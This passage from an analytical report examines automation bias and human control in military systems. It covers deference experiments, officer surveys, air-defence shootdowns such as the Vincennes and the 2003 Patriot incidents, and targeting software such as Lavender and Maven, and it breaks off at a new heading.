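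Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, used a task that people could do reasonably well by themselves. Participants saw eight grey pictures of places one after another, for 650 milliseconds each, and each picture had a symbol for enemies or for civilians. They then saw one of the pictures again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot agreed or disagreed with them. Its opinion was random, but participants didn't know that. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile from a drone. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

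In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58 per cent of the trials in which the robot disagreed. In the second, with 423 people online, they did so in 67 per cent. Their first answers were right 72 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 65 per cent in the second, but when the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 54 and 41 per cent of the time. Accuracy over the whole task fell by about half as much, because the robot agreed in the other half of the trials and people then nearly always kept their answer. Participants reversed their decisions about whether to fire just as readily, in 62 and 67 per cent of the disagreements.

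The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants in the second experiment reversed 68 per cent of their identifications when a humanoid robot with gestures and facial expressions disagreed, and 65 per cent when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. This is relevant to military software, which mostly resembles the text box. Participants' initial confidence mattered more. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged about 50 among those who changed their answers and about 66 among those who didn't.

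Participants also became about 16 points more confident when the robot happened to agree with them, although its agreement contained no information. In a real operation, a commander who hears that the analyst is sure of a target and that the software agrees may think there are two independent opinions when there is hardly more than one.

The participants trusted the robot too much, since its advice was worthless, but their trust may not have been unreasonable. The robot told them that it could make mistakes, but nobody told them how often, and they never learned whether an answer had been correct, so they had no way to calibrate their trust. People who were about half sure of themselves deferred to a machine that they had rated as more capable at the task. Holbrook and colleagues therefore measured how much people trust a machine when they have no record of its performance. Soldiers can be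 in a similar position, because a crew may never hear that it hit the wrong target. But the task was mainly a test of memory, and the researchers say that it bears no resemblance to real military procedures for detecting threats.

### Cadets and officers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the algorithm's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. The researchers then looked only at rounds in which the algorithm was wrong and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, among other things. They estimated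 that cadets followed the wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 12) and civilians about 18 per cent (15 to 21).

The cadets also paid more attention to what they heard about testing. They switched almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whereas the young civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often in the experiment, but the cadets couldn't have known that, and in real life a record of thorough testing is a good reason to trust a system more.

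Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI explain the difference, though they accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets did know more about AI, but in the statistical analysis neither a person's background in AI nor their practice score predicted whether they followed wrong advice. The cadets still did better after the analysis adjusted for both, so something else must account for much of the gap. However, the analysis assumed a straight-line relationship, so it could have missed a rise and fall like the one in the larger study. The cadets may have been more careful people to begin with, or may have taken a military task more seriously. They were also all at one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and had answered in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets were volunteers who received a small amount of course credit, and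 293 of the 529 the course director contacted did not complete the survey.

The same paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure would mean that distrust is the bigger problem and that military training does nothing to reduce it, but it is doubtful. The number of rounds in the calculation matches the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the algorithm confirmed it therefore seems to count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness, that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own first answer. They also could not test for errors of omission, since participants could revise an answer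 only after receiving advice.

Better evidence of distrust comes from surveys of serving officers. *Trust but Verify*, published by the Modern War Institute, describes Lushenko's October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the services draw their future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enhanced military technology in a war against a major power, with randomly varied features, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, producing more than 800 ratings. They trusted the technology more if it was not lethal, if a human supervised it and if it rarely misidentified targets. Trust also rose if the technology spared civilians, protected the officers' own troops and contributed to the mission, and if its use complied with international law. Trust fell sharply for systems that would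 kill autonomously.

One officer wanted to see "precision above 95% accuracy" before trusting a strike system that had no human to hold accountable. If the officer meant that 95 out of 100 alerts should be right, the system in the invented example falls far short. To meet that standard, it would have to reduce the share of harmless aircraft it wrongly flags to about 0.05 per cent, one fortieth of the present rate, while still catching 95 per cent of the hostile ones. An officer who hears that a system is "98 per cent accurate" might think it already meets the standard.

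These officers may not represent the whole force. Lushenko calls them a convenience sample and notes that older people may be more sceptical of AI. In November 2023 he put the same questions to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students across the United States to become officers. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept misidentified targets, especially if the system contributed greatly to the mission. Their answers may be more relevant to daily use, because junior officers are more likely than future generals to operate these systems. The cadets' trust also contrasts with the caution that Kahn and colleagues observed at West Point, although Lushenko asked people what they would trust rather than observing what they did.

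Lushenko argues that his results contradict claims that soldiers uncritically defer to machines. The results show that many officers have reservations, but people with reservations may still defer. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, observed something similar among 62 US military cadets, who worked for three months in a command-and-control simulation with either a robot or a human assistant. At the end, the cadets were given a wartime dilemma and chose among five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, which here meant letting the civilians die. Afterwards, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human.

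Several cadets advised by a robot wrote that they didn't trust its moral judgement. One called it "a computer program" that "does not know moral correctness". Yet the robot's advice seems to have changed the group's answers about as much as a person's did, and hardly anyone explained their choice by saying they were following instructions. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. Because the dilemma had no correct answer, the study can't show that anyone trusted the robot too much. The groups were also so small that it could have missed a considerable difference between the two advisers. No group reconsidered the question without advice, so part of the change may have come from thinking again. Still, the study is a reason to be wary of predicting how soldiers will respond to a machine's advice from what they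 say about the machine.

People may also support a system they doubt. Lushenko (2023) argues in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may endorse AI-enhanced weapons without trusting them, and calls this a serious problem. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 members of the public in nine countries in January 2026. Contrary to their expectations, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. The researchers suspect that some people regard AI as dangerous but necessary. An officer who thinks this way could distrust a targeting system, say so in a survey and still approve its proposals because the enemy has one too.

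Distrust can also depend on who is in danger. Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported in 2017 that American troops who coordinate air support preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones when ground forces were under fire. Drone operators disputed this. If it is true, people may be less exacting when only strangers are at risk, though none of the experiments tested this directly. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", so the thought of killing innocent strangers had some restraining effect.

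### From the survey screen to the crew

Horowitz and Kahn justified testing ordinary citizens by arguing that fairly junior personnel do the job of telling aircraft apart, and that there was no reason to expect the public to do it differently. The later West Point results count against this, since cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of a similar age. For short tasks with a clear picture to check, experiments with lay people probably overstate how easily a machine's wrong advice would mislead soldiers. A trained crew can also ask colleagues, check other sensors and draw on some knowledge of what normally flies through its area.

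But other features of a crew's work could make its members less careful than the cadets. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which left little time for complacency to set in. The algorithm was also wrong in about half of the rounds, and armies would not knowingly field a weapon that bad. Real operators may see hundreds of correct identifications before the first serious error, and people check least under these conditions, according to Lyell and Coiera's review. Real operators are also sometimes tired and afraid. An unnecessary delay might get them killed, whereas a cadet in the experiment lost nothing by hesitating. The 8 per cent should therefore not be read as an error rate for the US Army, or the 67 per cent from the robot experiment as one for drone crews.

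The greatest difference is that participants in these studies answered alone, while crews work under orders. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation causes the resulting mistakes, even if the operator has no automation bias. The Patriot crews whose instructors taught them to trust the system are an example. Lushenko describes subtler influences. Some people decide how far to trust a machine by watching how others use it, and the wish to do what superiors expect is likely to be especially strong in the armed forces, where leaders set the culture. One person's complacency could therefore become the standard for a whole unit, including newcomers who arrived with well-calibrated trust.

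Kahn and colleagues suggest studying the effect of such procedures with teams in a laboratory. Researchers could give several teams the same software, with the same known error rate, and instruct only some of the leaders to criticise delay. They could then replace the members one by one and observe whether the newcomers still approved alerts too quickly after the leaders had stopped complaining. If the newcomers did, the researchers would have seen a norm form and could measure how many more wrong approvals it caused than the members would have made alone.

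## What do failures of air defence systems show?

Inquiries into air defence accidents have produced some of the most detailed records of how crews work with automated weapons. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied 28 air defence systems and some of the worst failures. They conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, and that armed forces have come to regard this smaller role as appropriate.

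An air defence system has a radar that finds and tracks objects, a command post whose computers classify them and rank the threats, and launchers or guns. Many systems also send a radio query called "identification friend or foe" (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer with a code. The operator is in the loop in manual mode, but in automatic mode is on the loop and can only stop an attack.

### What the 28 systems can do

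At least sixty states have used the systems in the study. Eleven are short-range weapons, such as Phalanx, that serve as a last line of defence. Another eleven, including Patriot and Iron Dome, protect a wider area, and the other six intercept ballistic missiles. Bode and Watts gathered information on what each system does automatically and how upgrades have changed it, drawing on manufacturers, defence ministries, think tanks and the press. As rough measures of human control, they recorded how quickly a system can fire after detecting a target and how many targets it can handle at once.

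Several of the short-range weapons need only about six seconds to react. The Russian S-400 needs nine or ten and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. With that many targets, an operator would have less than a third of a second to consider each one. Bode and Watts argue that a long series of incremental software upgrades has left operators with a role that is minimal but also "impossibly complex". Operators have little to do until the system makes a mistake, which they must then recognise within seconds.

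Some people outside the armed forces also seem to accept this role. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to stay within the bounds of meaningful human control. Its reasons were that these weapons work in fairly controlled surroundings, aim at munitions rather than people and allow a person to override them. This could mean that existing military practice has become a benchmark even for campaigners, but the campaign may instead have reached its view through these arguments.

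The catalogue mostly records what the weapons can do, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that forces may leave automatic functions switched off, under rules of engagement that outsiders can't see. Not every upgrade shrinks the human role. The Crotale system, for example, gained an infrared camera that helps operators tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone. Bode and Watts look to accidents for evidence of what crews actually do.

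### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Fourteen months earlier, the captain of the American frigate *Stark* had decided not to fire at an Iraqi jet, which hit the ship with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The United States then gave its commanders in the region much more freedom to shoot. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system that links radar, computers and missiles. Its operators had never used it in combat.

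The crew came to believe that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, although Aegis correctly showed that it was climbing. They radioed warnings and took the lack of a reply as hostile, but the airline pilot was probably not listening on those channels. The captain decided to fire four minutes after the aircraft appeared on the radar, and all 290 people on board died.

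One explanation for the reported descent is that the airliner's track number changed. Aegis first assigned it 4474, then automatically switched it to 4131, the number that a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, was using for it. 4474 went to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier, so anyone on the *Vincennes* who asked about 4474 would have received that aircraft's figures. Another possibility is that someone read out the airliner's shrinking distance as its altitude. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) adds that the display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Sailors had to compare readings taken at different times and work out the change in their heads or on paper during a battle.

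The crew misinterpreted correct data about the aircraft's altitude, but it is less clear that they rejected a correct identification. The Pentagon's inquiry, which Bode and Watts cite, found that Aegis could not determine types of aircraft and left that to human judgement. However, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian.

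The *Sides* had no Aegis but received the same data over a radio link. Its captain did not fire, because the aircraft "simply had not behaved like a combat aircraft". His specialists recognised the civilian transponder code at almost the moment the *Vincennes* launched its missiles. A captain could therefore make a better decision with the same data, at least when he was not in a gunfight. After a seven-year research project on how people work under such stress, the Navy changed the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error.

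### The Patriot and two friendly jets

The US Army's Patriot system shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives an insider's account. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and, after the accidents, led the Army's attempt to make operators more vigilant.

In late March, the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, so the battery's crew seemed to be under attack. The aircraft did not answer an IFF query. The crew had about a minute to decide. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire, and both men in the Tornado died. The British inquiry found that the computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, which made it easier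 for an aircraft to fit the criteria. It also listed the Tornado's IFF equipment, the battery crew's training and the battery's isolation from other units among the factors.

Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made the launchers ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare, and did not know or remember that they were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for a target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot. The standby setting was meant to give people more control, but it also added to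 what they had to keep track of.

The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so in Hawley's view this put Patriot out of action. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down. The Army later added more oversight of launches and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen their training much, and Hawley reports that the same kinds of mistake still occurred in later tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

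Hawley counts two attacks on friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. Ding counts three in 12, or 25 per cent, because he includes an incident in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot, noticing this, destroyed the battery with a missile, hurting nobody. As in the earlier example with 1,000 aircraft, these percentages don't measure how often the system misjudges an aircraft, because they leave out the friendly aircraft that flew past Patriot batteries unharmed.

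### Flight 752 and Flight MH17

On 8 January 2020, Iran had just fired missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in response to the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Its air defence units expected retaliation, and an Iranian commander said they had received several warnings of incoming cruise missiles. Near Tehran, the crew of a Tor-M1, a short-range system mounted on a vehicle, mistook Ukraine International Flight 752 for a cruise missile and fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people on board.

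The crew had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. The operator tried to get permission from higher command but could not get through, because of either jamming or heavy traffic on the network. The airliner was in a civilian flight corridor, and its speed and height did not resemble those of a cruise missile. The unit probably lacked a full picture of the air traffic around it. In July 2020 Iran's civil aviation authority reported another cause, that the crew had failed to realign the radar after moving the vehicle. This put the radar's bearings off by 107 degrees and could have made a departing airliner appear to be approaching.

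Bode and Watts rely on press reports from the days after the crash and do not know whether the Tor was in manual or automatic mode. They think manual is more likely, since an airliner is unlikely to have met the computer's criteria for a cruise missile. Iran denied for three days that it had shot the plane down, then blamed human error. Bode and Watts object that this hides the role of a system that requires snap decisions. They have a point about the ten seconds available for a decision, but a shared display of civilian flights or a working link to headquarters could have prevented the attack without changing how automated the system was.

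The cases also include Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17, which a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Investigators traced the Buk to Russia and the launch to territory that pro-Russian separatists controlled. A Buk battery normally has a radar vehicle and a command vehicle, but this launcher seems to have operated alone. Its crew may have thought they were shooting at a Ukrainian military transport plane. More than ten Ukrainian military aircraft had been shot down in the region in the previous four weeks, yet Ukraine had left the airspace open to airliners.

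The downing of MH17 is relevant to a study of how air defence can kill civilians, but it is poor evidence about automation. Bode and Watts concede that the degree of human control is uncertain. The expert they quote on the Buk's automatic functions describes what happens after launch, when the target has already been chosen. The launcher also seems to have had less computer support than usual, which suggests that the problem was more a lack of information than deference to a machine. Because the crew's training and orders are unknown, it is hard to conclude from their actions what armed forces regard as appropriate.

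### Different failures

Bode and Watts attribute these accidents largely to the complexity of human-machine interaction. That is broadly true, but this explanation covers quite different failures, as the table shows for the four other attacks.

| Aircraft | What the system presented | What the crew did | Weakness in training | Weakness in design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | Correct altitude, possibly under a changed track number | Misread or misreported it | No combat experience with Aegis | No indicator of climb or descent |
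| Tornado | A missile that did not exist | Trusted the classification | Crews learned to trust the system | Broad criteria and unreliable IFF |
| F-18 | A missile that did not exist | Gave an order that unintentionally caused a launch | Director unaware or forgetful of the mode | Interference created false tracks |
| Flight 752 | An airliner's speed and height, probably with a wrong bearing | Took it for an expected cruise missile | Probably inexperienced | No full picture of air traffic |

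The Tornado shootdown is the only fairly clear example of over-trust, or automation bias, and even there the crew had little else to go on. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have done much better, because they would have had the same minute to decide and the same poor information. The F-18 was shot down because of confusion about modes, and the director may have been quite sceptical of the track and still have caused the launch. In the two airliner cases, the crews seem to have trusted their own expectations more than the data. Efforts to reduce automation bias would have done little to protect those passengers, and making crews more sceptical of their systems could even have made the *Vincennes* crew perform worse.

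### Crews, organisations and contractors

Hawley attributes the failures mainly to poor training. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Army trusted Patriot so much that it gave operators less training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. The remaining training was largely rote drills to get crews certified. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, because nobody in the crew can question it. He had warned of this in an unpublished paper in 1992. A member of the team that investigated the 2003 accidents told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in that year's war.

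Hawley is less sure that training can solve the problem. A general once asked him how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In his experience, people are very bad at this, and he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises an almost autonomous weapon. Better training would probably prevent some accidents, apparently including the confusion over launchers. But if Hawley is right, operators could still miss rare mistakes even with twice as much training.

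Kahn and colleagues at CSET compare how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. Both systems can identify and attack targets automatically. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy assigns several sailors to identify an aircraft even when the computer could do it. Each approach led to a disaster. The CSET report concludes that an organisation can shape automation bias through its rules and training, but cannot remove the risk by relying more on the machine or more on people.

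This comparison is useful because the technology is similar, but part of the difference may come from design. Aegis crews can switch on automatic identification and automatic firing separately, whereas Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing. The Navy training manual that the report quotes also dates from 1991, so it may reflect what the Navy learned from the *Vincennes* rather than how that crew had trained. The manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty. But although the Navy favours human judgement, the manual also teaches the dangerous rule that sailors must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and they can't get the right response.

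Ding traces the problem further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. Under the waterfall model, officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and writes the program, and the future users test it near the end, when major changes have become too expensive. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had served on ships with earlier systems in the Vietnam War. In the mid-1970s he argued for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he recalls screaming at his boss about it. He says the Navy reviewed the specifications in one meeting of a few hours. Government auditors also found that Aegis tests had been unrealistic, because crews could work out roughly when and from where a mock attack would come. The auditors did their interviews before the *Vincennes* fired, although their report came out three weeks afterwards.

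Ding finds the same pattern in Patriot. Training exercises had shown that its IFF performed poorly, and a Pentagon advisory panel later said that it "remains puzzled" about why nobody had fixed it. Tests had also shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected this nor warned operators about it in training. These examples make a good case that users should have more influence on design. They don't show how much the waterfall model adds to the risk, because Ding studied three accidents and one success, and the success was software that scheduled evacuation flights from Kabul in 2021, which is very different from a weapon. To estimate the added risk, he would also need to study weapons that came out of the same process and caused no accidents. He admits that the false track in the F-18 case would have been hard to discover during development.

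The three accounts are compatible. The F-18 was shot down because interference created a false track, the batteries were in automatic mode, and an officer did not have that mode in mind. Changing any one of these might have saved the pilot. Hawley's and CSET's accounts matter more for the theory of procedural norms, because they describe routines that a force taught and rewarded. Ding's account supports Bode's view that people far from any battlefield decide part of the human role, though the engineers and officials he describes seem to have neglected the question more than they answered it.

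### Successes and other victims

In his review of Bode and Huelss's book for Air University Press, Highley also objects to its choice of cases, which overlaps heavily with that of Bode and Watts. He argues that human failure was a root cause of every accident in the book, so the accidents provide little evidence about autonomy and might even be a reason for more of it. He points out that Aegis operates only as people have instructed it, even in automatic mode, and that the crew can leave that mode at any time and later find out from the system why it acted. He also complains that the book ignores the far more numerous successes.

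His first objection is strong for the *Vincennes* but weak for the F-18, where the machine reported a missile that did not exist and a battery fired when nobody meant it to. People had written the settings, but that did not help an officer who had forgotten which ones were in force. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, goes further and suggests that automatic mode might have saved both airliners by classifying them as friendly. This is possible but speculative. Aegis could not recognise types of aircraft, and according to one description, the Tor's automatic mode targets everything that its IFF does not recognise as friendly, which could include an airliner.

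Highley is right about selection, because we can't tell from a set of disasters how often crews fail. Bode and Watts claim that their cases are representative, but one of the other cases they name is Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which a Soviet fighter pilot shot down in 1983. Highley doesn't count the successes either. He also argues that the public and lawyers have had years to point out any loss of human control. Bode and Watts take the same lack of debate as a sign of tacit acceptance. It is consistent with both views, so it can't show which is right.

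A fair assessment also counts the people whom air defence saves or fails to save. Hawley supports automatic modes against large salvos of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot. People have also died because air defences did not fire. Besides the 37 sailors killed on the *Stark*, 28 American soldiers died in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991 when a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile. Its computer had been running for so long that a timing error had built up. Specialists had already written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect anyone to run the computer that long without restarting it.

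The right policy depends greatly on the situation, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a captain counts only lives, and expects an attacking aircraft to kill 37 people if it is not shot down and a mistaken shot at an airliner to kill 290. Firing saves lives on average only if the aircraft is more than about 89 per cent likely to be hostile (290 divided by 327). Now suppose a missile would kill 28 people if it is not shot down, and a mistaken shot would kill the two crew of a friendly jet. Firing then saves lives on average if the target is more than about 7 per cent likely to be hostile. Real commanders must consider much more, including the law. But a drill for firing early that makes sense against ballistic missiles could be disastrous near an airport.

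Nobody seems to have a reliable count of the lives these systems have saved. According to official figures for the 1991 war, Patriot destroyed 79 per cent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent of those fired at Israel. A congressional report put the figure below 9 per cent. Kahn and colleagues at CSET write that Patriot and Aegis have been widely regarded as successful since the late 1980s, but this is evidence of their reputation more than of their performance.

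### Following procedure

The Patriot crew of 2003 escaped blame because it had followed procedure, and Huelss saw this as a sign of a norm. Hawley agrees that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. But he reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F-18 case for not stopping the missile after its launch, which Hawley thought unfair. The board apparently still expected an officer to overrule the system, which suggests that passive supervision had not become the whole standard.

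Clearing a crew may mean that the crew acted well, or only that it would be unjust to punish a young lieutenant for the Army's training, which would excuse the crew without approving of what it did. The reaction to the accidents suggests an excuse more than approval. The Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, and the Army told crews that the system could be wrong. Bode and Watts reply that such changes were tactical and that no one reconsidered whether so much automation was appropriate. This is a reasonable reading, but it infers acceptance of the human role from armed forces' failure to question it, and that failure is harder to demonstrate than approval.

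American law offers better evidence for their claim. According to Bode and Watts, it has required an "affirmative human decision" before ballistic missile defences such as Patriot use lethal force since 1987, but nobody has defined the phrase. Hawley writes that officials consider the requirement for human control met even by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". If so, routine practice has given the phrase its meaning, as the theory of procedural norms predicts. Hawley is only one source, though an unusually well-placed one.

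The history of Patriot's automatic mode supports the theory even more. The mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for defence against nuclear missiles. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode, because the system handled ambiguous situations badly. Crews used the mode in the Gulf War against Scuds, which were too fast for step-by-step human decisions. The apparent success made the Army confident, and by 2002 it had made automatic mode the default in its guidance. The written standard therefore followed the practice, apparently without much public debate.

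Necessity explains the use of automatic mode against ballistic missiles, but not why the Army cut training or taught crews to trust the system without question when the apparent threat was something else, as in the Tornado case. Kahn and colleagues at CSET note that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track. Crews therefore continued to trust the system when the situation no longer justified it. However, all this happened within one army, and the accidents led it to move away from this approach, at least in part.

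## What happens when software recommends the targets?

A Patriot crew has only seconds to decide before the missile arrives, but an officer who approves an attack on a building, or on a man asleep at home, usually has longer. If the officer still decides in seconds, the target's speed isn't the reason. Decision support systems, which propose targets and leave the approval to a person, are therefore a better test than air defence of whether routine practice can set a standard of human control. Much of the evidence comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the American war with Iran in 2026.

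### From raw data to a ranked list

The process starts with data from many sources. The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System. In Iran, the system collected radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications and combined them into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. That article draws on a talk by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer.

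Some of the software recognises objects. Engineers train an algorithm on images and video, often labelled by people, and it then marks similar objects in new footage. Other software links records. It may connect a vehicle in a drone video, a phone signal from the same street and an old database entry, and present them as facts about one place or person. If a link is wrong or the entry is out of date, the mistake carries through to every later step.

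The software can then score each candidate by how closely it resembles known targets, and sort the candidates by score. A score of 80 out of 100 may mean only that a person shares many of the features the designers chose, rather than that there is an 80 per cent chance the person is a fighter. As with SKYNET, somebody also has to decide how far down the list to go. Stanley said the military also used Maven for later steps, to find the unit best placed to strike a target and to propose how to attack, including the direction and the munitions.

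People label the training data, choose features, set the cut-off for recommending a target and maintain the databases. An analyst then examines a recommendation, and a commander decides whether to strike. Officials who promise human control usually mean these last two steps, but the earlier choices determine which recommendations the analyst sees and what information comes with them.

### Lavender and Gospel

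In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into an Israeli program called Lavender. His sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked directly with AI-generated targets, according to Progressive Hub's excerpt of the article.

They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point the list held as many as 37,000 names. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, intelligence officials knew the system was only 90 per cent accurate. The data also included some civil defence workers, which could have led the software to treat rescue workers' habits as signs of militancy.

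The sources also described very little checking. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the software had chosen someone or examine the raw intelligence. In an extract in Longreads (2024), one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was male. According to Common Dreams, another source, whom +972 called B., said that "at first, we did checks". A decline in checking would fit the research on complacency.

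Two other programs reportedly worked alongside Lavender. Habsora, or "the Gospel", proposes buildings and other physical objects as targets, and an earlier +972 report said it generated them "almost automatically". According to The Conversation, "Where's Daddy?" tracked people on Lavender's list and alerted the military when they returned home, often to their families. The timing matters for civilians because a strike on a man at home may kill his children, even if the software identified him correctly. One source told the Guardian that they were allowed to kill 15 to 20 civilians in an attack on a low-ranking target, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

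The phrase "90 per cent accurate" is ambiguous. If Lavender had wrongly flagged one in ten ordinary people in a population of about two million, the list would have contained about 200,000 names. A list of 37,000 fits better with the reading that about nine in ten people on it were militants. On that reading, around 3,700 people on the list were not militants, assuming the rate held for the whole list.

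Checking that a target is male would have removed few of these mistakes, because wrongly flagged men also pass the check. Suppose that out of 1,000 flagged people, 900 are militants, all of them men, and the other 100, including 20 women, are not. A reviewer who rejects only the women approves 980 targets, 80 of whom are not militants. The error rate falls from 10 per cent to about 8.

Israel's military, the Israel Defense Forces, denies most of this. In a statement published in June 2024 and updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says it is completely false that these tools select targets autonomously or that it uses them for strikes that violate international law. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups. According to the statement, neither Lavender nor Habsora may be the only basis for identifying a target. An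 analyst must examine the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander then assesses the expected civilian harm from that strike before deciding whether to carry it out.

The two accounts overlap more than the IDF's denial suggests. The IDF accepts that Habsora suggests objects for analysts to investigate, that it first used Habsora in an operation in 2021, and that Lavender organises data on individuals. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF also doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. One remaining dispute is about what Lavender does. The IDF told the Guardian that it had no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza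 a score.

The other dispute is about how carefully people checked. The IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while +972's sources describe what they say officers did. A busy unit can ignore a strict procedure, so the procedure doesn't refute the sources. But the sources are unnamed, and Fortune could not verify their claims. The Guardian also spoke to them, which makes it more likely that +972 reported them accurately but adds no independent witnesses. The six officers could truthfully describe their own units in the first weeks of the war and still be wrong about the army as a whole. Computer logs showing when an analyst opened each file, what else the analyst consulted and how many proposals were rejected would do much to settle the dispute.

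### What a longer review would cost

Suppose, as an illustration rather than an estimate of any army's practice, that software proposes 100 targets a day. One person spending 20 seconds on each can review them all in 33 minutes. At 30 minutes each, the review takes 50 staff-hours, or six to seven people working eight-hour shifts. The table extends this calculation to 1,000 targets and to the 37,000 names reportedly on Lavender's list.

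| Proposed targets | 20 seconds each | 5 minutes each | 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 minutes | 8.3 hours | 50 hours |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 83 hours | 500 hours |
| 37,000 | 206 hours | 3,083 hours | 18,500 hours |

Six or seven analysts are not many for an army at war, and 100 people could do even 18,500 hours of work in about 23 working days. A force that allows 20 seconds per target could therefore allow far more if it assigned more people or attacked fewer targets. Analysts who know the language and the area are scarce, and a fighter may move before they finish, but a commander can weigh these problems against the danger to civilians.

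A longer review also isn't necessarily a better one. A reviewer who has only a mistaken database entry to look at may learn no more in half an hour than in 20 seconds. Learning more depends on access to other information, such as a recent photograph or an account from someone who knows the neighbourhood.

### Maven before the Iran war

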